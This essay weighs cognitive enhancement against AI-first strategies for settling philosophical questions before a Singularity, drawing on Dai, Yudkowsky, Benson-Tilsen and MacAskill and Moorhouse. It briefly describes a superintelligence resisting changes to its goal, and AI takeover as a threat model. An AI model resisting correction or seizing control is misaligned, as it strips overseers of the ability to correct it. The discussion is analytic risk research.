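# Smarter People or Artificial Minds: Which Should Answer Philosophy's Hard Questions Before a Singularity?

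## Why hard philosophical questions might have a deadline

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds smarter than any present human begin improving themselves or their successors, so that change outruns ordinary human control. These minds could be machines, or people whose abilities technology has raised. Some writers on the safety of artificial intelligence argue that a Singularity would force humanity to act on philosophical questions it has never managed to answer, such as which beings matter morally and which physical systems are conscious. People have left these questions open for a very long time, but the worry is that they may need answers fairly soon, and that people as they are now may not find them in time.

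### What a Singularity would be

*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) traces the core argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who made it in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could do the same again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Chalmers distinguishes three stages: AI (at least as intelligent as an average human), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++, or superintelligence (which exceeds the best human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse). He argues that each stage will lead to the next unless a "defeater" (a disaster, a lack of will or active prevention) intervenes. Because people could actively prevent the next stage, the deadline is partly a matter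 of choice.

A separate argument concerns speed. Suppose the designers are themselves machines, and they double their computing speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules out the literal version, but he still thinks the arguments give some reason to expect speed and intelligence to go far past the human range in a relatively short time. That would leave little time for philosophy, whose debates have tended to run for centuries.

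It takes lock-in, and not just speed, to make a mistake permanent. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can reverse a choice about values or institutions any longer. People who defended slavery eventually died or lost power, and their successors could reconsider. A superintelligence with a fixed goal wouldn't have to die, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because a new goal would make the current one harder to achieve.

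The standard remedy for machines with bad goals is alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what its makers, or humanity, would want on reflection. The words "on reflection" matter because an AI that matched people's current preferences would also carry out their moral errors. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, say that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

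### Three open questions, and what hangs on them

Some of these questions are about morality, such as whose welfare counts and how to add it up. A civilisation might be able to support either a billion people with a welfare of 100 each or a trillion much simpler creatures with a welfare of 1 each. Theories that total welfare favour the creatures, by a trillion to a hundred billion, while theories that average it favour the people, by 100 to 1. On "variable-value" theories, an extra life adds less value as the population grows, so the answer depends on how quickly that value falls. All of these comparisons assume that the creatures have welfare that counts.

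Anyone who settles other planets or fills computers with digital minds has to choose what kinds of minds will live there. Restricting the future to beings like ourselves is also a choice, even if it looks like the cautious one. A commenter under *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a 2025 list of neglected problems by the computer engineer Wei Dai, guesses that the best use of resources would involve either a few minds much "larger" than human ones or a great many much "smaller" ones. The commenter says it would be a coincidence, on any of the popular theories, if human-sized minds were best.

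The mathematical question is how an ideal reasoner should treat claims it cannot prove. For example, the claim that a particular digit of π is even is already true or false, and no experiment bears on it. The ideal reasoner of textbook probability theory sees every logical consequence of what it knows, so it gives the claim a probability of 1 or 0. No finite mind can see every consequence, and philosophers have no agreed theory of what probability such a mind should give instead. This problem is called logical uncertainty.

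Another commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* describes how the problem could become practical. Two rival AIs are dividing up the universe, and one asks for a region in exchange for a region of a parallel universe in which a certain digit of π is even. If it is the millionth digit, the other AI can compute it, find that it is odd, and conclude that no such universe exists to trade. For digit number 10^43, the check might take around 10^43 operations (the commenter admits to not having worked this out), and both sides may prefer to use the computing power for something else. For digit number 10^(10^10), neither side can ever check, and the commenter suggests that they would treat odd and even as equally likely and split the difference. The commenter offers this as a way around the problem, but it assumes that those are the right odds and that one should bargain over possibilities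 that logic may already rule out, and both assumptions are in dispute.

Logical uncertainty also affects the choice between building AI directly and making people smarter first. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), Dai observed that this choice depends on how hard safe AI is to build. That difficulty is a matter of logical and philosophical uncertainty, and he saw no good formal tools for handling it.

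Another question is which physical systems are conscious. It becomes urgent when people must decide whether to upload themselves, because uploading relies on whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer. Chalmers holds that a system that duplicates our internal computational structure as well as our behaviour would also duplicate the important inner aspects of mentality. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that an emulated brain need not have a mind. If Chalmers is right, a society that uploads itself remains a society of conscious beings, though whether they are the same people is a further question. If Searle and Block are right, it may have killed itself without anyone noticing, because the emulations would still behave like the originals and insist that they were conscious.

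### Why progress in philosophy is hard to recognise

Dai, who is known for his work in cryptography, has spent years examining why these might not be ordinary unsolved problems that effort will solve. His 2019 essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* begins by roughly defining philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. Metaphilosophy is the study of what such questions are and what makes reasoning about them good or bad.

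Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics. Finding a proof may take centuries, but once it is found, other people can check it and end the argument, perhaps after a round or two of repairing flaws. In philosophy, somebody proposes an idea, others object, defenders answer the objections, and the exchange could continue indefinitely without settling the question. The number of possible moves also grows quickly. If every argument gets three replies, the tenth round contains 3^10, or about 59,000. In a later forum comment, Dai adds that philosophers who have read the same literature on a problem still reach very different verdicts, and that choosing which branch to explore takes a lot of intuition.

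He borrows an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, prints its answer and halts. Schmidhuber's general version can edit what it has already printed, and it counts as solving a problem if it eventually stops editing and the final text is right. Somebody watching such a machine never knows whether the current text is final. Philosophy seems to be in the same position. Even if humanity already had the right theory of consciousness, we couldn't tell from the theory that it needed no more revisions.

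Philosophical competence, the ability to make progress on questions with no agreed method, is hard to test in a person or a machine because the usual test compares answers with known ones, and these questions have no known answers.

One reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* objected that philosophy is good at asking questions but bad at answering them, and that it takes a manageable part of a big question and leaves that part to a science. A commenter on Dai's 2023 essay *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* raised a more radical doubt, suggesting that there may be no right way to do philosophy, much as there are no right preferences. Dai granted that this was "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it. But it wouldn't necessarily remove the deadline. Another reader pointed out that if there are no right answers, people still have to decide which approaches they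 endorse before they delegate to agents smarter than themselves, and that this is no less urgent.

### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, turned this into an argument about AI. A good long-term future appears to require right answers to many philosophical questions that are hard for humans. At first he could think of only three ways in which that might happen, assuming that everything else about the AI went well. Other people later suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic. The full list runs:

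1. People solve the important philosophical problems ahead of time and program the solutions into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, so that they understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into the AI, which then does the rest.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans to do it.
4. Humanity agrees to halt technological progress some time after AI arrives but before anyone colonises space, and spends thousands or millions of years on the questions, perhaps with help from AIs. This is a version of the long reflection, a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps.
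5. AIs are corrigible, meaning that they accept their users' control and correction. Some users care about getting philosophy right, their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe, and in the end enough of them find the answers, with no disaster in the meantime.

Solving all of these problems ahead of time looks difficult, because people have worked on some of them for hundreds or thousands of years without finding final solutions. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai recounts making partial progress on puzzles in probability theory, and then on decision theory (the theory of what makes a choice rational), without fully solving either.

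A general solution to metaphilosophy would replace many particular solutions, but Dai reported little progress on that too and found almost nobody else working on it. He argued that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so if people have made no progress by the time human-level AI exists, the AI probably won't help much. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, Dai's main critic in the discussion of the 2019 argument, saw no reason to believe that AI would be of little help. He thought that if the problem is solvable at all, it should only become easier with a corrigible AI to help.

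One option is to have the AI learn philosophy from people. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* splits philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new arguments, evaluating existing ones, and changing internally in ways that affect the other two. Machine learning might capture the evaluating, but there are too few examples to learn the proposing from, and the internal changes can't be seen from outside. Dai allows that it might work to drop those two parts and search for the arguments a trained evaluator scores highest, but he sees no way to be confident of this without a deeper understanding of metaphilosophy. A podcast discussion from the research group Forethought raises a less dramatic kind of failure, in which people reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre.

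The long halt requires everyone to agree to it, and to keep agreeing despite competitive pressure, for longer than any government has lasted. The length is a guess. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* gives thousands or millions of years. In the comments, Dai says it is fairly likely that at least a hundred years would be necessary, which he regards as much the same for planning purposes.

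The longest dispute was about corrigible AI. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms argues for a strict form, in which the AI defers entirely to its operators and has no views about how the world ought to be. Dai objects that this relies entirely on the humans, who have safety problems of their own. The wiki entry *Human safety problem* includes a description that compares a person to a badly designed AI, full of security holes and confused about its own goals, that has passed its safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. Great power, strange new options, or a very persuasive wrong argument could each push people outside that range even if the AI means well, and other people's AIs might push them outside it deliberately.

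Shah was nonetheless most optimistic about this last approach. He argued that overseers who care about philosophy will worry about their values drifting, and a corrigible AI that knows this will take care. Dai replied that because companies compete for customers, the AIs will probably obey ordinary users who don't share the worry. If the AIs obey the companies instead, he added, the companies gain power that is itself corrupting. Shah agreed that the second point was a problem. On the first, he hoped that the overseers would keep most of the power, but that seems to depend more on politics than on the AI.

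Dai gives no probabilities for the routes. Because a good outcome needs only one of them to work, his pessimism depends on them all failing together. That is plausible, because slow philosophy directly hurts the first two routes and the other three involve corruptible humans. A commenter called Shmi at first dismissed the list as an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that if people look for solutions over a long period and every plausible one turns out to be hard, that is some evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi accepted this but pointed to quantum electrodynamics, which became the most precise theory in science while remaining, in Shmi's view, mathematically inconsistent. The example suggests that people may not need the foundations to get the results.

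Another commenter, William_S, questioned what seems to be the argument's weakest step, that the future will go badly if we lack the answers. Perhaps rough answers are enough for a pretty good future, and only the best possible one needs exact answers. Dai conceded a significant chance that we get lucky, but said that anyone trying to reduce the risk shouldn't count on it. This makes the argument a better reason to work on the problem than to despair.

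### The three positions

Much of the disagreement over what to do concerns enhancement, which means raising people's cognitive ability by genetic, medical or technical means. The usual measure is IQ, a score on reasoning tests scaled so that the average is 100. The standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the scores are, is 15 points. About one person in six scores above 115, one SD above the average, and about one in 44 scores above 130, two SDs above. *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* discusses producing many more people with IQs of 180 or higher, which is more than five SDs above the average. Roughly one person in twenty million would score that high if scores still follow a bell curve that far from the average.

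Those who favour enhancement first would delay superintelligent AI until substantially smarter people can work on the hard questions, partly because building a safe superintelligence may take more intelligence than building a dangerous one. Those who favour AI first would build advanced AI and use it to help find the answers. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog is hopeful about this approach but grants that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable. Others would postpone the answers because they think humanity doesn't need them yet, as long as it takes no irreversible step before it has them.

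## The case for making people smarter first

The case for enhancement first begins by separating the engineering problem of building any superintelligence from that of building a safe one. Anyone who can solve the second can also solve the first, but the reverse may not be true. In a 2011 essay on Singularity strategies, Dai considers what people should do if they are already clever enough to solve the first problem but not the second.

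### Two thresholds

Dai assumes that humanity will want at least one safe superintelligence sooner or later. He doubts that a world in which nobody is smarter than present humans could last billions of years. He expects that without a safe superintelligence, a dangerous one would eventually appear or civilisation would collapse. The remaining question is whether to write the AI from scratch or to make people smarter or upload brains first.

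Dai then supposes that there is some minimum level of intelligence below which the chance of building a safe superintelligence is negligible. He thinks people are at best barely smart enough to build an unsafe one. The threshold for a safe one can't be lower than the threshold for an unsafe one, and it would be a surprising coincidence if they were the same, so it is probably higher. For example, if building a safe superintelligence took at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there would be little point in having present researchers attempt it, however much money they had.

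Trying to build a safe superintelligence could also do harm, because a team might accidentally build an unsafe one or publish results that help somebody else build one. In the discussion under the essay, somebody suggested that researchers should therefore work on topics like metaphilosophy, which help only with safety, and avoid topics like logical uncertainty, which would help anyone build a powerful AI. Keeping the second kind of work secret seemed unlikely to succeed.

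Dai thinks it safe to assume that this risk of accidental disaster follows an inverted U as the builders' intelligence rises. Builders of low ability can't make anything dangerous, and those of very high ability would get the safe version right, so the risk is greatest in between. He proposes investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they have grown up. His alternatives are drugs, brain surgery and whole brain emulation. He adds that the future would be more likely to reflect at least some human values if enhancement ended in disaster than if an AI project did. Dai says he is trying to spell out an intuition, and nobody has measured how able builders must be to make something dangerous or to make it safe.

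### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a person needs an IQ of 145 to help build a superintelligence and 175 to help build a safe one. These numbers are made up, and IQ is only a stand-in for whatever ability the work takes. The effect of a 15-point gain then depends on where the person starts. Raising someone from 130 to 145 adds a dangerous builder, raising someone from 145 to 160 changes nothing, and raising someone from 160 to 175 turns a dangerous builder into a safe one.

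In a population of a billion whose IQs follow a bell curve, about 1.35 million people fall between the two thresholds and could build only a dangerous superintelligence, while about 290 are above the upper one and could build a safe one. If everyone's IQ rose by 15 points, the first group would grow about 17-fold, to about 22.7 million, and the second about 110-fold, to about 32,000. The second group would grow faster, but the first would gain about 21 million people who could cause a disaster, and one disaster may be enough. By contrast, a programme that raised a thousand people from an IQ of 150 to 180 would add a thousand people who could build a safe superintelligence, without adding any who could build only a dangerous one.

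Real thresholds would be gradual. In the table below, whose numbers are also invented, builders with an IQ of 145 have an even chance of getting a superintelligence to work at all. If builders with an IQ of 175 get one to work, it has an even chance of being safe.

| Builders' IQ | Chance they build a superintelligence | Chance it is safe if they do | Chance of disaster | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
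| 130 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 145 | 50% | 4% | 48% | 2% |
| 160 | 90% | 20% | 72% | 18% |
| 175 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 190 | 100% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

A small enhancement could be worse than none. The chance of disaster is the chance that the builders get something to work multiplied by the chance that it is unsafe. At an IQ of 160, that is 90% × 80%, or 72%. If today's builders are at 145, adding 15 points makes disaster much more likely, adding 30 leaves the risk about where it started, and only adding 45 brings it down to 10%.

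But this is the risk from a single attempt. At 145, half of the attempts produce nothing, and somebody will probably try again. If people keep trying until something works, the chance of ending up with a safe superintelligence is the figure in the third column, which rises with ability from 4% to 20%, 50% and 90%. The middle of the inverted U is therefore most worrying when people would have used the time gained from failed attempts, for instance to agree on a ban. If nobody can stop the race, even a small enhancement improves the odds of a safe outcome, though it may also end the race sooner.

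The thresholds may move as well. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. More computing power lets people build an AI with less understanding of how to do it, and he thought it did nothing for safety. The law is a quip with no data behind it, but the direction of the change matters. At that rate, the lower threshold in the example would fall from 145 to 130 in about 22 years, roughly the time a genetically selected child needs to become a researcher. As many people would then be above it as if everybody had gained 15 points, but nobody new would cross the upper threshold. Waiting for smarter people is risky unless something holds AI back in the meantime.

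### How smart is smart enough?

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that the upper threshold was so far away. He thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out how to build a safe superintelligence in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against others working on the strictly easier problem of building an unsafe one. If they failed, he expected it would be for lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either keeps improving with IQ above about 140.

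He also worried that a powerful enhancement technique would probably spread widely and speed up the whole economy, including AI research. He leaned towards the view that a slower-growing world has a better chance of a good outcome. The technique would benefit safety if only safety researchers had it, but keeping it secret looked very hard. His only suggestion, a weak one, was a technique with a serious drawback, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that a few people devoted to the problem might accept but most AI researchers wouldn't.

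A commenter replied that we should ask how often a team of people with an IQ of 150 would be right when they believed they had succeeded, and whether a team at 200 would be right more often, rather than whether the first team could succeed. The commenter also thought that smarter people would notice and respond to mistakes more quickly.

Enhancement could be valuable even if Muehlhauser was correct that ordinary clever people can find the answer, because it could help them tell whether they have found it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 teams arrive at a sound design and 70 at a flawed one, and that each team then checks its own work. If the teams miss half of the flawed designs, 35 teams are confident and wrong while 30 are confident and right. Now suppose that enhancement makes the teams no better at designing, but that they miss only one flawed design in ten. Then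 7 teams are confident and wrong, and a confident team is right about four times out of five. If all 37 confident teams went ahead, there would still be 7 disasters, which is an argument for letting very few teams try.

Muehlhauser's estimate assumes no AI race, so it isn't an argument against delaying AI. He and Dai disagree about what to do with the delay. Fifty to 150 years is long enough to raise two or more generations of selected children, so even someone who accepts Muehlhauser's estimate might want enhancement to begin at once.

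### How Yudkowsky came to favour enhancement

Yudkowsky is now the best-known advocate of enhancement, but he gave it only two sentences in his 2008 chapter. He wrote that smarter people would make safe AI easier to build and would help with other dangerous technologies too. But he added that enhancement was not necessarily safer or easier than safe AI, and that if AI was naturally much easier, people might not be able to make enhancement come first.

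He gave his reasons in a longer online version of the chapter. Uploading a person and then upgrading the upload would take more computing power than building an AI, and probably better brain science too, so somebody would build the AI first. He compared the plan to inflating a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when it would be easier to build the aeroplane. The brain also works within narrow limits, and people pushed far beyond them might go mad, which would be dangerous in someone creative enough to build an AI. He thought weaker enhancements would be safer but wouldn't add anything new, because the same effort could go into finding an existing brilliant person and asking for their help. This last objection only partly applies to Dai's plan, since a thousand von Neumanns might solve problems that one couldn't.

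Yudkowsky worried most about timing. He had considered both fields at the start of his career and chose AI, mainly because he didn't expect enhancement beyond the human maximum to arrive soon enough to matter. He feared that the biology would be slow, that regulators would refuse experiments on humans, and that even geniuses would need years to learn their subject. If people stopped working on safe AI in the hope that enhanced researchers would do it better, and those researchers came late, the wait could be fatal. He said he would be pleasantly surprised to be wrong and might then change jobs.

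By 2023 he had changed his recommendation. In an interview the day after *Time* magazine published his call for a moratorium on further AI training runs, he said that a sane planet would shut it all down and work on enhancement. He thought making people smarter had a chance of going right, while making an extremely smart AI realistically had none at that point. He still wasn't optimistic about enhancement, which he called one of several "Hail Mary" passes, or desperate long shots, and he doubted that there would be time for genetically engineered people. He seems to have changed his recommendation almost entirely because his hopes for AI had fallen.

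It also created a political problem. The 2008 chapter sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy, such as speeding up a useful technology, needs only one well-funded group. Slowing down a dangerous technology needs a majority, and halting one tends to need everybody's cooperation, which he dismissed as impossible to get. A plan that begins by shutting down AI development everywhere falls in or near that last category. In the 2023 interview he still thought governments were very unlikely to agree, and said he had written the article because friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were more open to the idea than he had assumed.

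### Researchers who know when they are right

The fullest recent statement of his view is *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares. It claims that humans are nowhere close to solving alignment, and that when they think they have solved it, this is only weak evidence that they have. It doesn't claim that alignment is impossible.

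Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with alchemy. Modern physicists know how to turn lead into gold with nuclear reactions. An alchemist who believed he had found the secret was in a very different state of knowledge, and in principle he should have been able to feel the difference, but alchemists reliably failed to. Yudkowsky described the danger in much the same way in his 2008 chapter, which contrasted alchemists with civil engineers. An engineer can explain why a bridge will carry at least 30 tons. An alchemist couldn't say how much lead would make how much gold, or why the recipe shouldn't turn gold into lead instead. The chapter concluded that not knowing how to build a safe AI isn't deadly by itself if you know that you don't know, and that the danger is mistakenly believing the AI will be safe.

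People usually survive overconfidence because experiments eventually correct it and a single mistake, such as an alchemist's, doesn't kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake with superintelligence would, so they want people who need less correction. They cite Einstein as evidence that such people can exist, because he worked out general relativity from very little data, long before satellite clocks could show its effects. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they might reach the point of succeeding whenever they expected to.

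Einstein is an awkward example, however, because he also spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked, when he was presumably about as intelligent as before. His career shows that someone can reason far ahead of the evidence, but not that they can tell when such reasoning is right, which the argument also requires. Whether that ability comes with intelligence is a separate and largely empirical question.

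One sceptic in a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's proposals doubted that thinking harder could replace experience. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the particles predicted by the theory of supersymmetry, and it didn't. If alignment is about as hard as physics, the sceptic argued, a theory that nobody has tested on advanced AI is probably wrong too, however clever its inventors. The sceptic also asked why a person with an IQ of 200 should be able to control a machine with an IQ of 400 when a person at 80 couldn't control a machine at 200. Another participant answered that the enhanced researchers would design a machine whose motives matched their own, so nobody would have to control it. This reply doesn't address the objection about testing.

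Yudkowsky and Soares also say that humans come "pre-aligned". Modestly smarter people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everybody else, and the smartest people alive already share the same basic social motives. They would only need to be smart enough to design a vast superintelligence, so they wouldn't have to stay sane while becoming one. This is an advantage over an AI whose motives nobody understands. But it doesn't address the inverted U, because the disasters in Dai's argument are accidents, which even people with excellent motives can cause. To reduce those, the enhanced researchers would also need better judgement about their own work. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced people might try to seize power, but they think the problem is manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, gain ability slowly and work in a well-designed institution.

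The plan requires the AI race to stop first, and then many enhanced researchers to work for years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it can't run alongside AI development and won't prevent a catastrophe in 2028 or 2032. They also say that even people well past Einstein's level probably couldn't solve alignment quickly enough under the pressure of an arms race. They are very uncertain that enhancement will work, and they recommend exploring several other routes that avoid AI. Readers who dislike enhancement can still join them in calling for a shutdown. Enhancement is what they currently favour doing afterwards, and a shutdown of only a few years would probably be too short for it.

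### Narrow targets and single attempts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement, addresses the question more directly in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, written in November 2025. He asks whether human intelligence amplification (HIA) would raise or lower existential risk (X-risk), here mainly the risk that AI kills everyone. His first reason for thinking it would lower the risk is that Yudkowsky, whom he regards as the best thinker on the subject, thinks so. We therefore shouldn't count the two men's views as independent evidence.

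Benson-Tilsen's other reasons help explain why there should be a gap between Dai's thresholds. He argues that making an AI that wreaks havoc takes less understanding than making one that ends up helping people, just as it is much easier to pile up nuclear material until it melts down than to get useful heat from it without a meltdown. Extra ability should therefore do more for good outcomes, because those are the outcomes that still need new ideas.

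The gap is wider because the two goals allow different numbers of attempts. Somebody who only wants a powerful AI can fail many times and learn from each failure, so trial and error can replace intelligence. Somebody who wants a safe superintelligence may get only one try, because the first serious failure could kill everyone, so they have to rely on theory and foresight. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point about good government, since there is only one US government and it changes slowly.

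I find the surgery comparison less decisive than it looks, because the AI companies could reply that surgeons also learned by trial and error.

Someone who held that view would add that early patients died and later ones benefited. If AI failures are visible and survivable for long enough, safety researchers can learn from them too, and the gap between the thresholds shrinks. The argument for making people smarter first is strongest if we can't recover from the first bad AI failure.

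The obvious objection is that some of the new geniuses would go and build AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts that it is valid and gives several answers:

- If society steers many of its cleverest people into dangerous research, that is a major problem in its own right, and a hard enough one that solving it may also take more brainpower.
- Smarter AI researchers would find it easier to see the danger for themselves, much as someone at home with exponential growth takes fright at the first thousand cases of a new disease.
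- AI researchers can now tell themselves that their critics don't understand the technology. That would be harder if the critics were obviously smarter and better informed than they were.
- Millions of geniuses working on cancer, ageing and cheap energy would remove much of the reason for wanting AI in the first place.

He concedes that very smart people can still deceive themselves, but he thinks this is harder when a danger feels concrete and near. Even a researcher who sees the danger clearly may carry on with the work, because a rival will do it anyway. Better understanding doesn't remove that incentive, although it might make an agreement to stop easier to reach.

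The last answer also conflicts with Muehlhauser's worry about growth. He and Benson-Tilsen both expect widespread enhancement to make society richer and more inventive. Muehlhauser feared that this would bring dangerous AI sooner, while Benson-Tilsen hopes that a richer society would have less need to gamble and more resources for watching those who do. Benson-Tilsen also wants enhancement to be widely available, so that the majority who don't want anyone to build such an AI can restrain the minority who do. In the example with invented numbers, enhancing everybody slightly was the riskiest policy. He hopes that most of the 21 million extra people able to build something dangerous would stop others from building it. Neither he nor Muehlhauser has much evidence about which effect would be larger.

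### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen also offers what he calls a three-line proof, though he admits it isn't really one. He argues that making people less smart wouldn't lower existential risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making people smarter would probably lower the risk.

This applies the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to catch status quo bias, the irrational preference for things as they are. Under the test, someone who thinks it would be bad to increase a trait also considers whether it would be good to decrease it. If they think both changes would be bad, the burden of proof is on them to explain why the present level is the best, though a good enough explanation can meet it.

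One possible explanation is that evolution has already tuned the brain. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen discusses a version of this called Algernon's law. If evolution could have made some change to the brain and didn't, the change probably doesn't help reproduction. More intelligence must therefore either bring other disadvantages or lie beyond what evolution could reach. That is a good reason to look for hidden drawbacks in any particular technique. But evolution selected for reproduction, not for surviving the invention of AI, so Algernon's law gives no reason to think that present intelligence is the safest level for a technological civilisation.

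A better explanation is that society has adapted to present ability. Power stations, hospitals and courts need about as much skill as people now have, so a fall in ability would be dangerous. A rise could be dangerous too, because many safeguards work partly because few people can make a devastating weapon. This explanation doesn't require the present level to be ideal in itself, since institutions would fit a different level just as well had they developed around it. It meets the burden of proof, at least for sudden changes.

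Dai's inverted U also casts doubt on the first line of the proof. If today's builders are on the rising side of the curve, making everyone a little less smart would reduce the chance that any given attempt ends in disaster. Muehlhauser's preference for a slower world raises the same doubt. Benson-Tilsen could answer that less able people would only postpone the problem, and would be worse at handling wars and pandemics in the meantime. That is plausible, but it is an argument about the long run that the three-line proof doesn't include.

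The test is also better suited to small changes than to large ones. At most it indicates which way to move from the present level, and on Dai's curve a small rise and a large rise can have opposite effects. In the overview, Benson-Tilsen aims for many people seven standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of about 205. Only one person in a trillion would score that high by chance, and fewer than a trillion people have ever lived. Evidence about the present level can't show whether a world with many such people would be safer.

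The reply from adaptation is an objection to fast enhancement more than to enhancement itself. If ability rises over generations, institutions can adjust by replacing safeguards that relied on dangerous skills being rare. That favours the slow enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, but it also makes the plan depend even more on a long halt to AI.

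## The case for having AI do the philosophy

Enhancing human intelligence takes decades, and its advocates need AI research to stop in the meantime. The case for having AI do the philosophy starts from the premise that the research probably won't stop. If it continues, people will face irreversible decisions at about the time when machines able to think about those decisions appear, because the same advances bring both. Those machines would also outnumber any group of enhanced people.

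### Labour that arrives on time

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computing power available for running AI models rises about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many copies each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

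Suppose 1,000 AI philosophers and 1,000 equally good human philosophers are working in some year. If both groups kept growing at the estimated rates, and philosophy kept its share of the AIs, there would be 625,000 AI philosophers and 1,082 human ones two years later. The estimates date from March 2025, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of the gains to slow over the following decade.

Having many AI philosophers would help because philosophical debates branch. If every move in a debate gets three replies, ten rounds produce about 59,000 branches. A thousand people can't follow them all, but 625,000 AI copies would be enough to assign ten to each branch. Copies of one model probably share its blind spots, so ten that agree may be little more reliable than one, but they could still find objections that nobody has had time to look for. Their owners could also assign them to neglected topics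 such as metaphilosophy, which Dai found almost nobody working on.

Speed may be another advantage of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate mathematics more than drug development, because mathematicians don't have to wait for slow experiments. Bentham's Bulldog argues that most philosophy doesn't require slow experiments either.

### What can wait for the machines

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper against the view that people only have to align a superintelligence and can then hand it every other problem. They accept this view for some challenges, but think that others, or the best chances to deal with them, will come too early for a superintelligence to help.

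| Challenge | Can preparation wait for aligned superintelligence? |
| --- | --- |
| Nanotechnology, and technology for reshaping people's preferences | Mostly, because both probably arrive late |
| Takeover by AI, or by people who control it | No, because it could happen before anyone has a superintelligence that would help |
| AI that distorts public debate | No, because it may come before AI that can help to govern it |
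| The rights and welfare of digital minds | Not entirely, because early laws and norms may last |
| Ownership of resources in space | Not entirely, though countries could agree to delay settlement |

Digital minds raise some hard philosophical questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what counts as death for a being that its owner can restore from a saved copy, and how to add up the interests of thousands of nearly identical copies. A superintelligence might eventually answer both questions well, but by then companies may own vast numbers of such minds and have trained them to say they prefer servitude. People can leave the theory of consciousness to AI, but they will probably have to write the first laws on digital minds before AI has worked that theory out.

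Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has a superintelligence, it no longer has that reason to share. Even perfect philosophical answers might be ignored if they arrived after that point.

### How an AI might become good at philosophy

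Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't predict when. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks AIs that miss the right answers would still probably come closer than humans do. This weaker claim is enough to support the case for AI first, because somebody has to make the decisions, and a human might be further from the right answers.

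One argument for optimism comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and holding the right theory of time presumably didn't help anyone have more children. Yet people ended up able to do some philosophy. AI developers could select for philosophical ability directly, so they should be able to produce better philosophers than evolution did by accident.

This assumes that people have philosophical knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know, for example, that the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem is one third. In this puzzle, experimenters wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing the memory of the first waking. On waking, the sleeper has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Other philosophers are just as sure that the answer is one half. The two sides can't both be right, so feeling sure is poor evidence of the ability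 to gain philosophical knowledge, which AI is supposed to share. The essay also gives less disputed examples, such as the belief that the universe is more than five minutes old, but people can know those without a superintelligence.

An unconscious AI might also lack evidence that people have, if one has to feel pain to see why it is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up many human intuitions, and that if this isn't enough, people should build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. But to know that they had succeeded, the builders would have to know which systems are conscious, which is one of the questions they wanted the AI to answer.

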